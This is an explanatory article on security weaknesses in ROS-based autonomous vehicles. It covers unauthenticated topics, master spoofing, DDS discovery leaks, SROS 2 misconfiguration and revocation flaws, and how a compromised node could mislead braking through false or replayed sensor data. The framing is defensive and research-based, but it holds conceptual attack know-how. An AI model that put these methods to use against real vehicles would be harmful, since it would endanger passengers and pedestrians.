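Replay depends on the anonymity of ROS topics, which means that a node receives messages on a topic regardless of which program published them. When the engineers of the example car replay the late braking, a playback program publishes the old scans on the point cloud topic in place of the lidar driver. The localisation and perception nodes process them as if the car were back on that street. A simulator can publish generated scans of imaginary streets in the same way.

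Engineers need this openness in the laboratory, but in traffic a hostile program could use it to publish data just as the playback program does. Restricting each topic to approved nodes would prevent this, but developers would have to set up permissions for every driver, recorder and diagnostic tool. In ROS 2, developers can choose to add these restrictions, but topics are open by default.

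## How a program joins a ROS network

Neither ROS 1 nor ROS 2 checks the identity of joining programs by default, so any program that can exchange data with a car's ROS nodes can join as a node. An attacker therefore first needs access to the car's internal network or control of a program already running on it.

The first developers of ROS left security out on purpose. They had no clear idea of the threats and were not security experts, according to *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018).

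### Registering with the ROS 1 master

Suppose the example car runs ROS 1 and its planning node needs the objects topic. Setting up the connection takes four steps:

1. The perception node registers with the master, giving its name, the topic it publishes, the message type and its network address.
2. The planning node registers as a subscriber to the topic, and the master sends it the perception node's address.
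3. The planning node contacts the perception node directly and asks for a connection. The perception node opens a port, which is a numbered entry point on its computer.
4. The planning node connects to that port and starts receiving objects.

A program never has to prove its identity. ROS 1 does compare both programs' checksums of the message definition and refuses the connection if they differ. This keeps incompatible programs from misreading each other's data, but it doesn't stop an intruder who has the definition, and the definitions of standard message types are public.

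*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) notes that any program can register as a publisher, a subscriber or both. It suggests that the developers were reluctant to change this partly because ROS 1's communication code exists separately in several programming languages, and every version would have needed the same fix.

### What an intruder can do in ROS 1

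Suppose an intruder has connected a laptop to the example car's network. The simplest attack is to register the laptop as a second publisher of objects. The master sends the laptop's address to the planning node, which then connects to both the laptop and the perception node. The planning node receives true and false objects on the same topic and processes both, unless its developers wrote code to tell them apart.

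The intruder can also cut off the real publisher by posing as the master. Every ROS 1 node has an interface through which the master sends it updated lists of publishers. The node doesn't check who sent a list, so the laptop can send the planning node one that contains only the laptop's address. The planning node then drops its connection to the perception node, while the master's records still look normal. The same interface also accepts requests to shut the node down.

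Eavesdropping is even easier. The laptop can subscribe to any topic, or it can read messages in transit because ROS 1 doesn't encrypt them. Zhu and colleagues think confidentiality may be the least important security goal for a robot, since its movements often reveal its commands. That is reasonable for a braking command, but a car's cameras also film pedestrians and passengers. DeMarinis and colleagues note that an attacker could use a robot's camera to choose a dangerous moment to move it.

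An intruder can also replay recorded messages, which are hard to reject because they were once genuine. A receiving node could check their timestamps, but the intruder can replace them. An intruder can also change messages on their way between two nodes, as Teixeira and colleagues did in a 2020 experiment cited by Chen, Der and colleagues in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*.

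Other attacks use up a system's resources. *CryptoROS*, which proposes a secure way for ROS nodes to communicate, describes how a node can publish so many messages that a topic's subscribers can't do useful work. The master can hold only a limited number of connections and does not close idle ones, so an intruder can also occupy them all and leave them idle.

Nodes that are already connected keep exchanging messages when the master stops responding, because their data never passed through it. But they lose access to the central parameter store, which is part of the master, and a node that restarts cannot register. If the example car's perception node crashed and restarted, the planning node would receive no new objects.

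Researchers proposed fixes long before support for ROS 1 ended. In *Security for the Robot Operating System* (2017), Dieber, Breiling and colleagues described the most common vulnerabilities and built protection for all communication channels into the ROS core. They tested it with the ROS versions of the time, but such protection never became standard in ROS 1.

### Discovery in ROS 2

In ROS 2, programs join a DDS network as "participants", each of which can contain one or more nodes. Discovery uses the RTPS protocol and has two stages. A new participant first announces itself and its network addresses by multicast, sending one message to a group address that all participants listen to, and repeats the announcement regularly. Participants that have found each other then exchange lists of the topics they publish and read, with the message type and delivery settings of each. If a publisher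 and a subscriber match, the publisher starts sending data directly to the subscriber.

In *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues explain that this design is appealing because the system starts without any configuration and has no single point of failure. An intruder in the example car could no longer keep a restarted perception node off the network by overloading one central program.

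The intruder could still join. Each participant now accepts or rejects others itself, and by default it accepts any that follow the protocol. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, 2026), a study of weaknesses in Autoware's code, makes the same assumption. Unless engineers turn on the optional DDS Security, using keys created with the SROS 2 tools, anyone with access to the DDS traffic may publish on topics, call services and change parameters.

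Most of the ROS 1 attacks therefore have a ROS 2 equivalent. The laptop can announce itself as a publisher of objects, and the planning node will match with it. The laptop can also subscribe to the camera images, replay old scans or flood a topic. Missing messages can be dangerous too. Haque and colleagues note that a subscriber can't tell a failed publisher from one with nothing new to report unless it checks timestamps or uses a DDS function that monitors whether the publisher is still active.

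### Domain numbers and silent listeners

Every ROS 2 system has a domain number, which is 0 unless someone changes it. Programs with different domain numbers don't discover each other. Two test cars on the same garage Wi-Fi could use domains 1 and 2 so that neither car's planner receives the objects the other car detects.

This prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, because a program joins a domain just by choosing its number. The number determines which network ports the participants use. The standard numbering starts at port 7400 and goes up by 250 for each domain. Port numbers end at 65,535, so there is room for only 233 domains, and an intruder who doesn't know the number could try them all.

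A listener can also learn from discovery how the system is built. In the example car, the announcements would show that one program publishes a trajectory and another publishes control commands, and which computers they run on. An attacker may not have to wait for an announcement. *ROSpace* (2024), a dataset of attacks on a ROS 2 system, includes an attack in which a forged packet makes a vulnerable version of DDS reply with a list of the running nodes. Much of this information is already public for Autoware, since anyone can look up its topics and message types.

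A listener can stay hidden by not joining the network. *ros2probe* (2026) presents a tool that lets engineers observe ROS 2 traffic this way. In tests with one, three and five participants, with ten runs for each setup, the number of discovery messages was indistinguishable with and without the tool running. ROS 2's standard command-line tools rely on a background program that joins the domain, which makes it visible to other participants. Checking the list of participants will therefore not reliably expose an eavesdropper.

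A silent listener can capture only the traffic that reaches it. Network switches often deliver multicast announcements to every connected computer but send other messages only to the intended one. The intruder might therefore learn the layout of the system without seeing any camera images. To receive the images, the intruder's laptop would normally have to subscribe, and it would then show up in discovery.

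### ROS systems on the open internet

Researchers have looked for ROS systems that strangers can reach. In 2012, McClean and colleagues set up a honeypot, a decoy meant to attract attackers, at the hacker conference DEF CON. It revealed that ROS sent messages and stored data unencrypted and left network ports unprotected, according to DeMarinis and colleagues' summary of the results, which McClean's team published in 2013.

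DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University searched the whole public internet for ROS 1 masters. They ran three scans between December 2017 and January 2018, each covering about 3.7 billion addresses over seven weekdays. They first looked for computers that accepted connections on the master's usual port, then ruled out services other than ROS and addresses that respond on every port. They asked the remaining masters for their lists of topics, services and parameters. They didn't read any sensor data or send any commands without the owner's permission.

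The three scans found 144, 122 and 102 masters. More than 70% were at universities or research institutions. Of the 144 in the first scan, 19 appeared to belong to complete robots, 37 appeared to belong to simulations, and another 37 had no other programs running. These categories are approximate because the researchers inferred them mostly from topic names.

With the owners' consent, DeMarinis and colleagues also tried to take over a robot at the University of Washington. They received 1.5 camera images a second and made the robot play sounds, but they couldn't move its neck until the lab gave them the message definition for that service, which it had never published. This protection was accidental, and the researchers suspect that an attacker could reconstruct such a definition from its checksum and partial knowledge of the format. A car that uses public message types would not have even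 this protection.

One of the exposed robots belonged to the researchers themselves. They had set their router to forward outside connections to the master for a research project and then forgotten to remove the rule, which left the robot open for months. The router still blocked connections to other ports, so they couldn't read the robot's sensors from outside. They could still send it messages, because in ROS 1 the subscriber opens the connection, and the router let the robot connect out to their computer. They changed the picture on its face and published joint angles. They could also have changed its arm controller's settings to make the arm swing unexpectedly.

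Chen and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, repeated the search with three scans from September to November 2023.

| ROS 1 masters on the public internet | 2017–18 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Found in each scan | 144, 122, 102 | 202, 196, 185 |
| Average | 123 | 194 |
| Average without cleaning robots | 123 | 137 |
| Share at research institutions | about 70% | about 35% |

Most of the increase came from robot vacuum cleaners and similar machines, which did not appear in the earlier results. If the shares are right, the number at research institutions fell from about 86 to 68.

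The 2023 scans also found 13, 9 and 8 systems that Chen and colleagues classed as autonomous vehicles and that showed no sign of being simulations. The researchers classed a system as a vehicle if its topic names mentioned a vehicle's CAN bus, traffic signs or traffic lights, or if its computer's name matched a model often used in self-driving projects. These counts are weak evidence about cars in traffic, because a computer on a laboratory bench could meet any of these criteria and the same system may have turned up in more than one scan.

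Chen and colleagues also ran 38 honeypots around the world in November and December 2023 to see whether anyone was looking for ROS. The honeypots received over 4,000 packets from more than 220 addresses, but the researchers found no malicious traffic aimed specifically at ROS. None of the packets sent to the ROS 1 decoys used the protocol needed to talk to a master. These results are some evidence against mass attacks on ROS in those two months, but they don't rule out targeted attacks, because someone targeting a particular vehicle would have no reason to probe a decoy on a rented server.

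They ran out of time to scan for ROS 2, but other researchers have searched for the protocols it runs on. In a one-month scan, Maggi and colleagues found more than 600 public DDS services in 34 countries. They had expected very few, because DDS is designed for local networks. Of these services, 202 leaked private network addresses. According to *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025), which describes the same work, 35 services kept replying endlessly to a single packet.

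*Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices* (Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues, 2024) reports a December 2023 scan for RTPS that found 708 services. The paper classes all of them as vulnerable, but its definition includes services that merely lack authentication or reveal sensitive information. The scan covered only ports 7400 to 7402, which belong to domain 0, so it would have missed systems using another domain's standard ports.

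Neither total is a count of ROS 2 systems, let alone cars, because DDS also runs in telecoms equipment, power plants and hospitals. A scan also misses any vehicle that is switched off or behind a router that blocks incoming connections, even if someone inside the vehicle could easily join its network.

### A flaw in a robot dog

A vulnerability published in February 2026 involves an open DDS topic in the Go2, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to *CVE-2026-27509 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, certain versions of the robot's software don't check who publishes on a topic that carries programs for it to run.

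An attacker on the same network as a Unitree Go2 robot can join domain 0 and publish a message containing code. The robot saves the code and links it to a button on its physical controller. When someone presses the button, the code runs with full control of the robot's computer. The link remains after a restart. VulnCheck's *Unitree Go2 Missing DDS Authentication Enables Adjacent RCE* rates the severity at 8.5 out of 10 and credits Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng with the discovery.

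The attack on the Go2 needed both an open topic and a receiving program designed to store and run code. Most topics carry data such as images or positions, and a false message on one of them can mislead the receiving node without giving the attacker control of its computer. The example car has no topic that accepts code, so the same attack would not work there, although an intruder could still join domain 0 and publish false objects.

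The NVD entry doesn't mention ROS. The flaw is in Unitree's use of Cyclone DDS, one of the DDS products that ROS 2 supports. A ROS 2 developer who wrote a similar program with the default settings would create the same weakness.

### Is a closed network enough?

Many engineers would reply that outsiders should never reach a robot's internal network. ROS-Industrial, a project that adapts ROS for factories, recommends connecting the ROS computer to the robot controller through one network card and to everything else through another. DeMarinis and colleagues recommend firewalls, isolated networks and virtual private networks (VPNs), which give approved remote users an encrypted connection. They report that every PR2, a research robot from Willow Garage, came with a VPN already configured.

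This argument is serious when applied to a car. None of the example car's seven topics has to leave the vehicle, and checking or encrypting every message takes computing time that the driving software could use. Someone who can plug a cable into the car could probably also tamper with its brakes. If the network really were closed, leaving ROS open inside it would add little risk.

A car in commercial service has several connections to the outside. One is telematics, the mobile data link to the car's operator. If the computer that handles this link is also on the ROS network, an attacker who takes it over remotely can join the network like any other program. A flaw in the telematics software could expose every car that runs it, unlike a cut brake line, which affects only one.

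Some attackers may not need to join the network. Haque and colleagues list maps, calibration files, messages from other vehicles and commands from remote drivers as outside inputs that the software passes to its internal nodes. An attacker who can falsify one of these at its source can influence the car through a connection its designers meant to allow.

Remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere helps a stuck car, needs a network connection to the car. The ROS 2 project's own threat model includes remote operators among the people who interact with a robot. A manufacturer may also keep its own connection. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) reports that researchers found in 2025 that Unitree robots stayed continuously connected to the company's servers, which created a possible way in that owners might not know about. An attacker who needs access to the local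 network may therefore not need to be near the robot.

Web applications can also exchange messages with ROS nodes through a program called Rosbridge, for example to show a vehicle's position on a dashboard. Rosbridge offers encryption and access controls, but DeMarinis and colleagues found that all of these were optional and off by default. They also found 15 Rosbridge servers on the public internet.

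Maintenance ports are a particular problem for driverless cars. Technicians need to connect a laptop to read diagnostic data. Zhu and colleagues often found exposed network or USB ports on robots, and consider them especially risky on robots that move around with little supervision. A robotaxi carries strangers with no driver to watch them, so a port within a passenger's reach would do little to keep an attacker out.

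Simple mistakes can also open a network that its designers meant to keep closed. Zhu and colleagues describe a warehouse robot that ran its own Wi-Fi hotspot with a default password. Anyone who connected could reach every device inside the robot, including the controller that cut power to the motors when a laser scanner detected an obstacle. That controller also had a default password, and the researchers showed that an attacker could change its program so that the robot, which carries up to 250 kg, still detected people in its path but no longer stopped for them. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

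Separating the hotspot from the internal network would have blocked this attack, and a firewall between the telematics computer and the ROS nodes would help a car in the same way. But a firewall at the edge of the network doesn't check messages between programs inside it. If the example car's data logger contained malicious code from a supplier, it could publish false objects without crossing the firewall.

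## How ROS 2 authenticates and encrypts, and where that fails

DDS Security can keep an intruder's laptop out of a car's ROS 2 system by authenticating programs, limiting the topics each one can use and encrypting their messages. Researchers have bypassed it in several tests, but in most of them the attacker already controlled a program with valid keys, which is a much stronger position than having a laptop plugged into the car.

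### From start-up to the first message

DDS Security gives each participant a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which it can show to anyone. The participant signs data with its private key, and others check the signature with the public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs a certificate that links each public key to a name, so others know whose key it is. The car's developer would normally run the CA on a computer outside the car.

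Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues (2022), in *SROS2*, describe the methods that ROS 2 uses. In the example car, the control node and the vehicle interface would go through these steps:

1. The control node loads its private key, its certificate and two files that a CA has signed. The governance file sets rules for the whole domain, such as whether to admit participants without certificates. The permission file lists the topics that this participant may publish and read.
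2. The control node announces itself through discovery, and the vehicle interface replies.
3. They exchange certificates and check the CA's signatures. Each also sends the other a random challenge to sign, which proves that the other holds the private key as well as the certificate.
4. They agree on a shared secret using the Diffie-Hellman method, which lets two programs calculate the same number without ever sending it.
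5. The vehicle interface checks that the control node's permission file allows it to publish control commands. The control node checks that the vehicle interface may read them.
6. The control node sends the key for its messages, using the shared secret to protect it.
7. It encrypts the first command with AES-GCM, a standard cipher that also adds a short code calculated from the message and the key. The vehicle interface rejects the command if the code doesn't match.

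The intruder's laptop would fail at step 3 because it has no certificate from the CA. Copying the control node's certificate wouldn't help without its private key. Steps 1 to 6 happen when two participants connect, and after that only step 7 repeats. Macenski and colleagues add that the encryption stops outsiders from replaying captured messages into the network.

### Who may send a control command

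In the example car, the permission files for four of the nodes could contain these rules:

| Node | May publish | May read |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | trajectory | objects, pose |
| Control | control command | trajectory, pose, vehicle status |
| Vehicle interface | vehicle status | control command |
| Data logger | nothing | all seven topics |

Only the control node's file includes the right to publish control commands. If malicious code in the data logger tries to publish one, the vehicle interface ignores the command because the logger's file doesn't include that right. The code can't add the right, because changing the file would invalidate the CA's signature. A real file would be longer, since ROS 2 nodes also need access to parameter services and some shared topics.

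A rule that lets only the control node publish control commands fails unless that node has its own enclave. An enclave is a set of keys, certificates and permissions that one or more processes use. All nodes in the same process share an enclave and so have the same rights. If engineers run planning and control in one process to avoid message delays, the planning node can publish control commands too.

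The ROS 2 documentation's *Understanding the security keystore* describes an even simpler setup, with every process in one enclave. That would keep the laptop out but allow the data logger to control the brakes.

### What SROS 2 automates

Setting all this up by hand would take a lot of specialist work. SROS 2 is a set of tools that creates the CA, keys and certificates, writes the governance file, and translates permissions from ROS names into the names DDS uses. It stores the results in a folder called a keystore.

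SROS 2 can also draft the permissions by recording which topics each node uses in a running system. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues warn that this snapshot can easily miss brief events such as service calls. For example, if nobody calls Autoware's service for switching to autonomous driving while SROS 2 takes the snapshot, the draft may leave it out, and the car would later refuse the request. Developers therefore have to run the system with the draft permissions, look for refusals in the logs and correct the files, often several times.

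A draft of this kind also copies existing mistakes. If the logger publishes on a topic it doesn't need, the tool will give it permission to keep doing so.

### Off unless someone turns it on

ROS 2 leaves security off by default, even when the keys and other required files are present, according to *ROS 2 Security* in the ROS 2 documentation. *Setting up security*, also in the documentation, lists three settings that engineers need: the location of the keystore, a switch that turns security on, and a strategy for handling errors.

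ROS 2's security strategy can be permissive or enforcing. In permissive mode, the default, a participant with missing or faulty security files starts without protection, while in enforcing mode it refuses to start. Nav2's *ROS 2 rclcpp + rcl*, a code reference for the Humble release, shows that ROS 2 treats any value other than "Enforce" as permissive, so misspelling it selects permissive mode.

Suppose a technician replaces the example car's computer and enters the wrong location for the keystore. In permissive mode, all eight nodes start without protection. They can still exchange messages, so the car drives normally and nobody notices that its topics are open. In enforcing mode, none of the nodes will start until the technician corrects the location.

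In enforcing mode, a control node that crashes during a journey can't restart if its certificate has expired since it started. Engineers need to check expiry dates before the car leaves the depot and make sure it can stop safely without that node.

### Old permissions that still work

In *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (2022), Deng, Xu and colleagues looked for flaws in the design. They built a simplified model of ROS 2's communication code and searched it with a model checker, a program that explores a system's possible states, for any that broke one of six rules. One rule was that a participant's rights must always match those the system's owner has set. The method can miss flaws, but it found four in the Eloquent, Foxy and Galactic releases.

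In the threat model, an attacker fully controls one robot in a group whose owner has configured SROS 2 correctly. That robot has its own valid keys, but the attacker can't forge certificates or break the encryption.

Two of the flaws let the robot keep rights that the owner had withdrawn. When the owner issued a new permission file, SROS 2 replaced the old one but didn't cancel it. The robot could save a copy of the old file and load it later, because the CA's signature on it was still valid. It could also keep the old permissions by not restarting the affected node, because ROS 2 loaded new permissions only when a participant started.

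Deng and colleagues simulated both attacks. In an airport, a cleaning robot kept its old permissions as it received new ones for each area, until it could control the automatic doors in every area it had cleaned. It then closed doors on other robots. On a campus, a robot kept its access to another robot's location topic and published false positions faster than the real ones arrived. The central controller planned the other robot's route from the wrong starting point, and that robot crashed into obstacles.

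When the attacks were repeated with three small physical robots, the victim robot hit walls and other robots if its own obstacle avoidance was off. With obstacle avoidance on, the robot stopped working because the controller's commands conflicted with its sensor readings.

A car's nodes change tasks less often than these robots do, so a car should have fewer outdated permissions, but some could be left over from development. Suppose the example car's engineers let the data logger publish point clouds so that it could replay recorded drives, then removed that permission before the car went into service. Malicious code with a copy of the old permissions file could use it to publish false point clouds until the file expired.

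The ROS 2 developers have partly fixed this. They first added instructions for revoking certificates by hand. According to Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features*, since the 2022 Humble release an enclave can also hold a certificate revocation list, which names certificates that participants should no longer accept. Curran and colleagues' 2024 survey repeats Deng's finding without mentioning this change.

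To revoke the logger's certificate, the owner still has to give the logger a new one, put the old one on the revocation list and deliver the list to every enclave that might otherwise accept it. Permission files identify their holder by name, so a new certificate under the same name might still match the old permission file. The GitHub user victomteng1997 reported both flaws to the SROS 2 project in *Security vulnerabilities due to the lack of revocation and validation processes* (2021), and the report was still open in February 2025. Sabouri (2026) still lists weak revocation as a vulnerability.

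### What an eavesdropper can still learn

Encryption hides the contents of messages but leaves some information about them exposed. In November 2020, *Who Controls Your Robot?* by Goerke, Timmermann and Baumgart compared ten ways of protecting ROS and found that none met all the paper's requirements. Nine worked with ROS 1, but the developers of four had published little or no code, and two others had not changed significantly since 2016 and 2017.

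Goerke and colleagues found that ROS 2 can be secured with DDS Security or with a VPN between the computers. When they tested DDS Security on the Eloquent release, it sent permissions, including node and topic names, as readable text. A VPN hides these names but can't stop one node from using another's topics, so they suggest combining the two. In the example car, a VPN would protect the cable between two computers, but only DDS Security could stop the data logger from publishing control commands.

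Deng and colleagues found a similar leak in the default settings, which signed the outer layer of network messages without encrypting it. In a simulated clinic, they used the leak to record other robots' locations every minute and guess their tasks. They also found official example projects whose permission files described other nodes' rights, so any robot with such a file could read those rights.

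These leaks matter less for Autoware because its topic names are already public. Neither study tested a release newer than Galactic, so they don't show how much the current release, Lyrical Luth, leaks.

Changing the settings wouldn't hide traffic patterns. Deng and colleagues noticed that DDS sends a separate copy of a message to each receiver. The copies are nearly the same size and leave at almost the same moment, so an eavesdropper can work out which programs share a topic without decrypting anything.

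### When several tenants share one system

In *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (2025), Xia, Gao and Shi studied systems that run software from several parties, or tenants. Such systems are common. Of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects they collected, 45 used packages from outside developers. They assumed that the attacker controlled at least one node and that the tenants were separated by containers, which isolate programs on the same computer. Most of their tests used the ROS 2 release Humble, which Autoware 2.0 can also run on.

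A new ROS 2 node normally inherits its parent's restrictions. Xia and colleagues found that a malicious node could avoid this by using internal functions or the standard command-line tools to create a node with different settings. In a simulated office, a cleaning robot without access to the doors opened one by creating a node with the doors' domain number and namespace (a prefix that groups names). This is unsurprising, since neither setting involves a secret.

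The same method can reportedly also bypass SROS 2 by giving the new node a different enclave. Any program that has an enclave's files and uses an accepted name can load it. This attack requires a leaked private key, which would defeat almost any key-based system. Turning security off for the new node wouldn't be enough, because protected participants normally reject those without certificates.

Still, a key can leak through careless installation. SROS 2 creates all enclaves in a single keystore. If engineers copy the whole keystore to the example car and run every node under the same user account, malicious code in the data logger can read the control node's private key. Giving each container only the enclave it needs would prevent this. The CA's private key should never be in the car, since anyone who has it can sign new permissions.

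Another weakness is that permissions cover whole topics. Many Autoware nodes share a topic named /tf, which carries positions, including the car's own. Any node allowed to publish one kind of position there can publish all of them. In simulation, Xia and colleagues published false positions on /tf and made the car's estimated location drift from its real one. DDS Security does not check whether an authenticated node sends true data.

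Information can also leak from one topic to another. Autoware's error monitor reads a diagnostics topic and republishes much of the same information on a second topic for display. A node without permission to read the first topic could still collect details of the car's hardware from the second. This can happen even when the permissions are enforced correctly, so whoever writes them also needs to know where the data is republished.

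Xia and colleagues also tested the official bridge between ROS 1 (Noetic) and ROS 2 (the development version). The bridge has permission to use protected ROS 2 topics, but anyone can use the ROS 1 side. A malicious ROS 2 node without access to a camera created a ROS 1 node, received the camera's images through the bridge, turned them upside down and shut down the program that displayed them. A team that keeps one old ROS 1 driver could therefore expose every topic the bridge carries.

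The ROS 2 maintainers acknowledged these concerns and discussed them at a meeting of the project's management committee, but the paper reports no resulting fix. The problems with shared topics and the bridge come from how ROS assigns rights, so newer releases probably have them too unless the maintainers have changed this.

Xia and colleagues recommend tying each enclave to a specific node, authenticating the sender of every message, and inspecting packages before use. They built a tool that finds topic names in a package's code to catch clashes between tenants. It found 92.6% of the 539 topics they had identified by hand.

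### What protection costs

SROS 2 seems to add little overhead for small messages. Deng and colleagues ran navigation and exploration software on TurtleBot robots and found that turning on SROS 2 did not significantly increase processor use, which was 42.5% and 45.2% respectively. They also measured delays, but only for messages of up to 4 KB.

An additional defence encrypts each message for chosen receivers and lets them verify the sender. It blocked the attacks its designers tested, but added about 4 milliseconds per message and raised processor use to 62.9% and 72.3%. They consider the delay negligible because cloud-dependent robots wait much longer for the network. That argument doesn't apply inside a car, where a message may pass through four or five nodes before the brakes respond.

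None of these measurements covers camera or lidar traffic. Longer messages take more work to encrypt, and an uncompressed 7 MB camera image is about 1,700 times the size of the largest message in Deng's tests. The default SROS 2 settings that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues published add to this work because they encrypt the data, encrypt the part of the network message that contains it, and then sign the whole message.

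A rough calculation shows why this could matter. If a processor can encrypt or sign 1 GB per second, each of the three operations on a 7 MB image would take 7 milliseconds, or 21 in total, and the receiver would need about as long to undo them. In those 42 milliseconds, a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 60 centimetres. A faster processor would shorten the delay, but a car with seven cameras would have far more data to process.

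Engineers might prefer to sign camera images without encrypting them, because a forged image is more dangerous than a stolen one. But Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues admit that authentication and encryption are difficult to configure separately in SROS 2.

Sabouri notes that DDS Security also adds more overhead when DDS guarantees delivery than when it sends each message only once, and that the difference matters most for topics with 100 to 1,000 messages a second. Autoware's control command is sent 33 times a second, well below that range.

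Earlier studies found significant effects on processor time and throughput, but Goerke and colleagues warn that these studies mostly used simple tests with two nodes. A carmaker would have to measure the delay in its own vehicle, with all its sensors running.

### Keys for a whole fleet

Managing the keys may be harder than encrypting the messages. A certificate authority (CA) reduces the work within one car because each node needs only its own certificate. Without a CA, eight nodes would need 28 separate key exchanges to cover every pair.

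A fleet of 1,000 example cars would still need 8,000 certificates and private keys. If the certificates lasted a year, the operator would have to renew about 22 a day on average. The operator would also need a secure way to install new keys when a garage replaces a computer.

The operator could save work by giving every car the same eight keys, but a thief who extracted them from one car could then use them in all the others. A separate CA for each car would avoid this, since a car's internal nodes don't need to trust those of another car, but the operator would then have 1,000 CAs to protect.

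In 2022, the developers of SROS 2 wrote that it had no special tools for delivering keys and permissions to robots, and they listed certificate updates among its limitations. Xia and colleagues point out that nobody can change an enclave's expiry date after the enclave is distributed. Cancelling an enclave before that date means updating the security files on all devices and restarting the nodes, which an operator can't do while a car is carrying passengers.

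### How many teams use it

Nobody seems to have counted how many ROS 2 vehicles have DDS Security turned on. Sabouri reports that teams often give up on it altogether because configuration and certificate management are complicated. In a survey of the ROS community that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite, 73% of participants thought they hadn't invested enough in protecting their robots, and only 26% said they had invested at all. The survey covered security in general, so it doesn't show how many participants used DDS Security.

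It is just as unclear how many Autoware vehicles use DDS Security. Autoware runs on ROS 2, so the protection is available, but someone has to write permissions for its many nodes and turn it on. Companies that run Autoware may do this without announcing it. Most research vehicles probably run without it, because it is off by default and takes so much work to set up.

### The case for the design

The maintainers can fairly argue that DDS Security uses established cryptography and an open standard. According to the ROS 2 design article on DDS Security, every compliant DDS product must support the same built-in protections, so developers can switch vendors without losing them. *Distributed Robotic Systems in the Edge-Cloud Continuum with ROS 2* (2022) reported one team's claim that SROS 2 did not fully follow the standard, but predicted that later versions would correct this.

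Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues see usability as a major obstacle to security, which they regard as work that a team must repeat whenever the robot changes. They applied SROS 2 to a simulated TurtleBot3 running widely used navigation and mapping software. This shows that SROS 2 can protect more than a two-node demonstration, though an Autoware car is a much larger system.

The tests support the maintainers when the attacker is an outsider. Neither Deng nor Xia showed a program without valid keys publishing on a protected topic in a system that used only ROS 2. Coding errors can still undermine the design. Some DDS products check the signatures on permission files incorrectly, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-24010* (2025), a public vulnerability record.

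The maintainers' case is weaker against an attacker who already controls a node, as the tests with outdated permissions and shared topics showed.

A carmaker can reduce these risks without waiting for a new version of ROS 2. It can use enforcing mode, run the control node in its own process with its own enclave, and prevent other programs from reading the node's private key. It could also use separate topics for different kinds of position so that the permissions could distinguish between them, but it would have to change every Autoware node that relies on /tf.

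## How one compromised node can reach steering and braking

A compromised node, one running an attacker's code, can reach a car's steering and brakes in two ways. It can publish on a topic that belongs to another node, such as the control command. It can also publish false data on its own topic, and the nodes that read the topic will act on it. Enforced permissions stop the first attack but not the second, because in the second the node does only what its permission file allows.

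### Why a shared message system concentrates risk

Perception, planning and control in the example car all use the same message system, and each node acts on the messages in a topic without checking who sent them. By default, any of the eight nodes can write to any of the seven topics, giving 56 node-topic pairs. The car needs only seven of these, one writer per topic, so the other 49 are unnecessary. A ninth node would add seven more unnecessary pairs, even if it only showed a map to the passengers.

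Real stacks are larger. *AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) counts 20 modules and 71 topics in Apollo 5.0, which would make 1,420 module-topic pairs if every module could access every topic.

Besides replaying recorded drives, engineers use this openness to simulate faults. *Fast and Realistic Automated Scenario Simulations and Reporting* (2025) describes a test tool for a self-driving race car that sits between the nodes. It renames the topics so that every message reaches the tool first, then republishes each message unchanged or with a simulated fault. The other nodes run as before and don't detect the tool.

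A hostile node can mislead a self-driving car by replaying old sensor data. In *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), the attacker's program subscribed to the lidar topics of a simulated car running Autoware. It stored recent scans and republished them with new timestamps, each just before the next genuine scan. In one test, the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for an object that existed only in the old data. Enforced permissions would have blocked the program unless it was running inside a lidar driver.

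### What enforced permissions leave open

Enforced permissions remove all 49 surplus pairs, so malicious code in the data logger can no longer send a braking command. The other seven nodes can still influence the brakes through the data they are supposed to publish:

| Compromised node | What it may publish | Shortest route to the vehicle interface |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar driver | point cloud | through localisation and control |
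| Camera driver | images | through perception, planning and control |
| Localisation | pose | through control |
| Perception | objects | through planning and control |
| Planning | trajectory | through control |
| Control | control command | direct |
| Vehicle interface | vehicle status | already there; it operates the brakes itself |
| Data logger | nothing | none |

Permissions therefore remove 88% of the write rights but cut off only one node in eight from steering and braking. They would cut off a larger share in a real car, which has more programs that only read data, such as displays and diagnostic tools.

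Suppose malicious code controls the perception node when the pedestrian steps off the kerb, and it leaves the pedestrian out of the list of objects. The planning node has no other source of information about pedestrians, so it keeps the trajectory at 50 km/h, and the control node follows it. The planning and control nodes both work correctly, and DDS Security accepts every message.

The malicious code could also report a pedestrian who isn't there and make the car brake when the road ahead is clear, and the vehicle behind might hit it. The false object doesn't have to be convincing. *MirrorGuard* (2026), a study of phantom objects that mirrors create in lidar data, points out that Autoware's planner stops for any obstacle in its path, whether or not the software has labelled it a car.

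The threat model in *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a compromised Autoware node that sends correctly formatted messages with outdated, inconsistent or out-of-range values. The attacker may aim to make the car drive slightly worse without causing an immediate crash.

### Rights to parts of a message

A message can have dozens of fields, and a node allowed to publish to a topic can change all of them. Hong and colleagues looked for overprivilege in individual fields, meaning rights to read or write data that a node does not need for its task. They assumed that the attacker controlled one module and that SROS, the security extension for ROS 1, enforced permissions correctly.

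They rarely found modules with rights to whole topics they didn't need. This is consistent with the 49 surplus pairs in the example car, which exist only when nothing enforces permissions. The surplus rights they found were to individual fields. Some modules received fields they never used. Others only copied a field from one message into another but had the right to change it.

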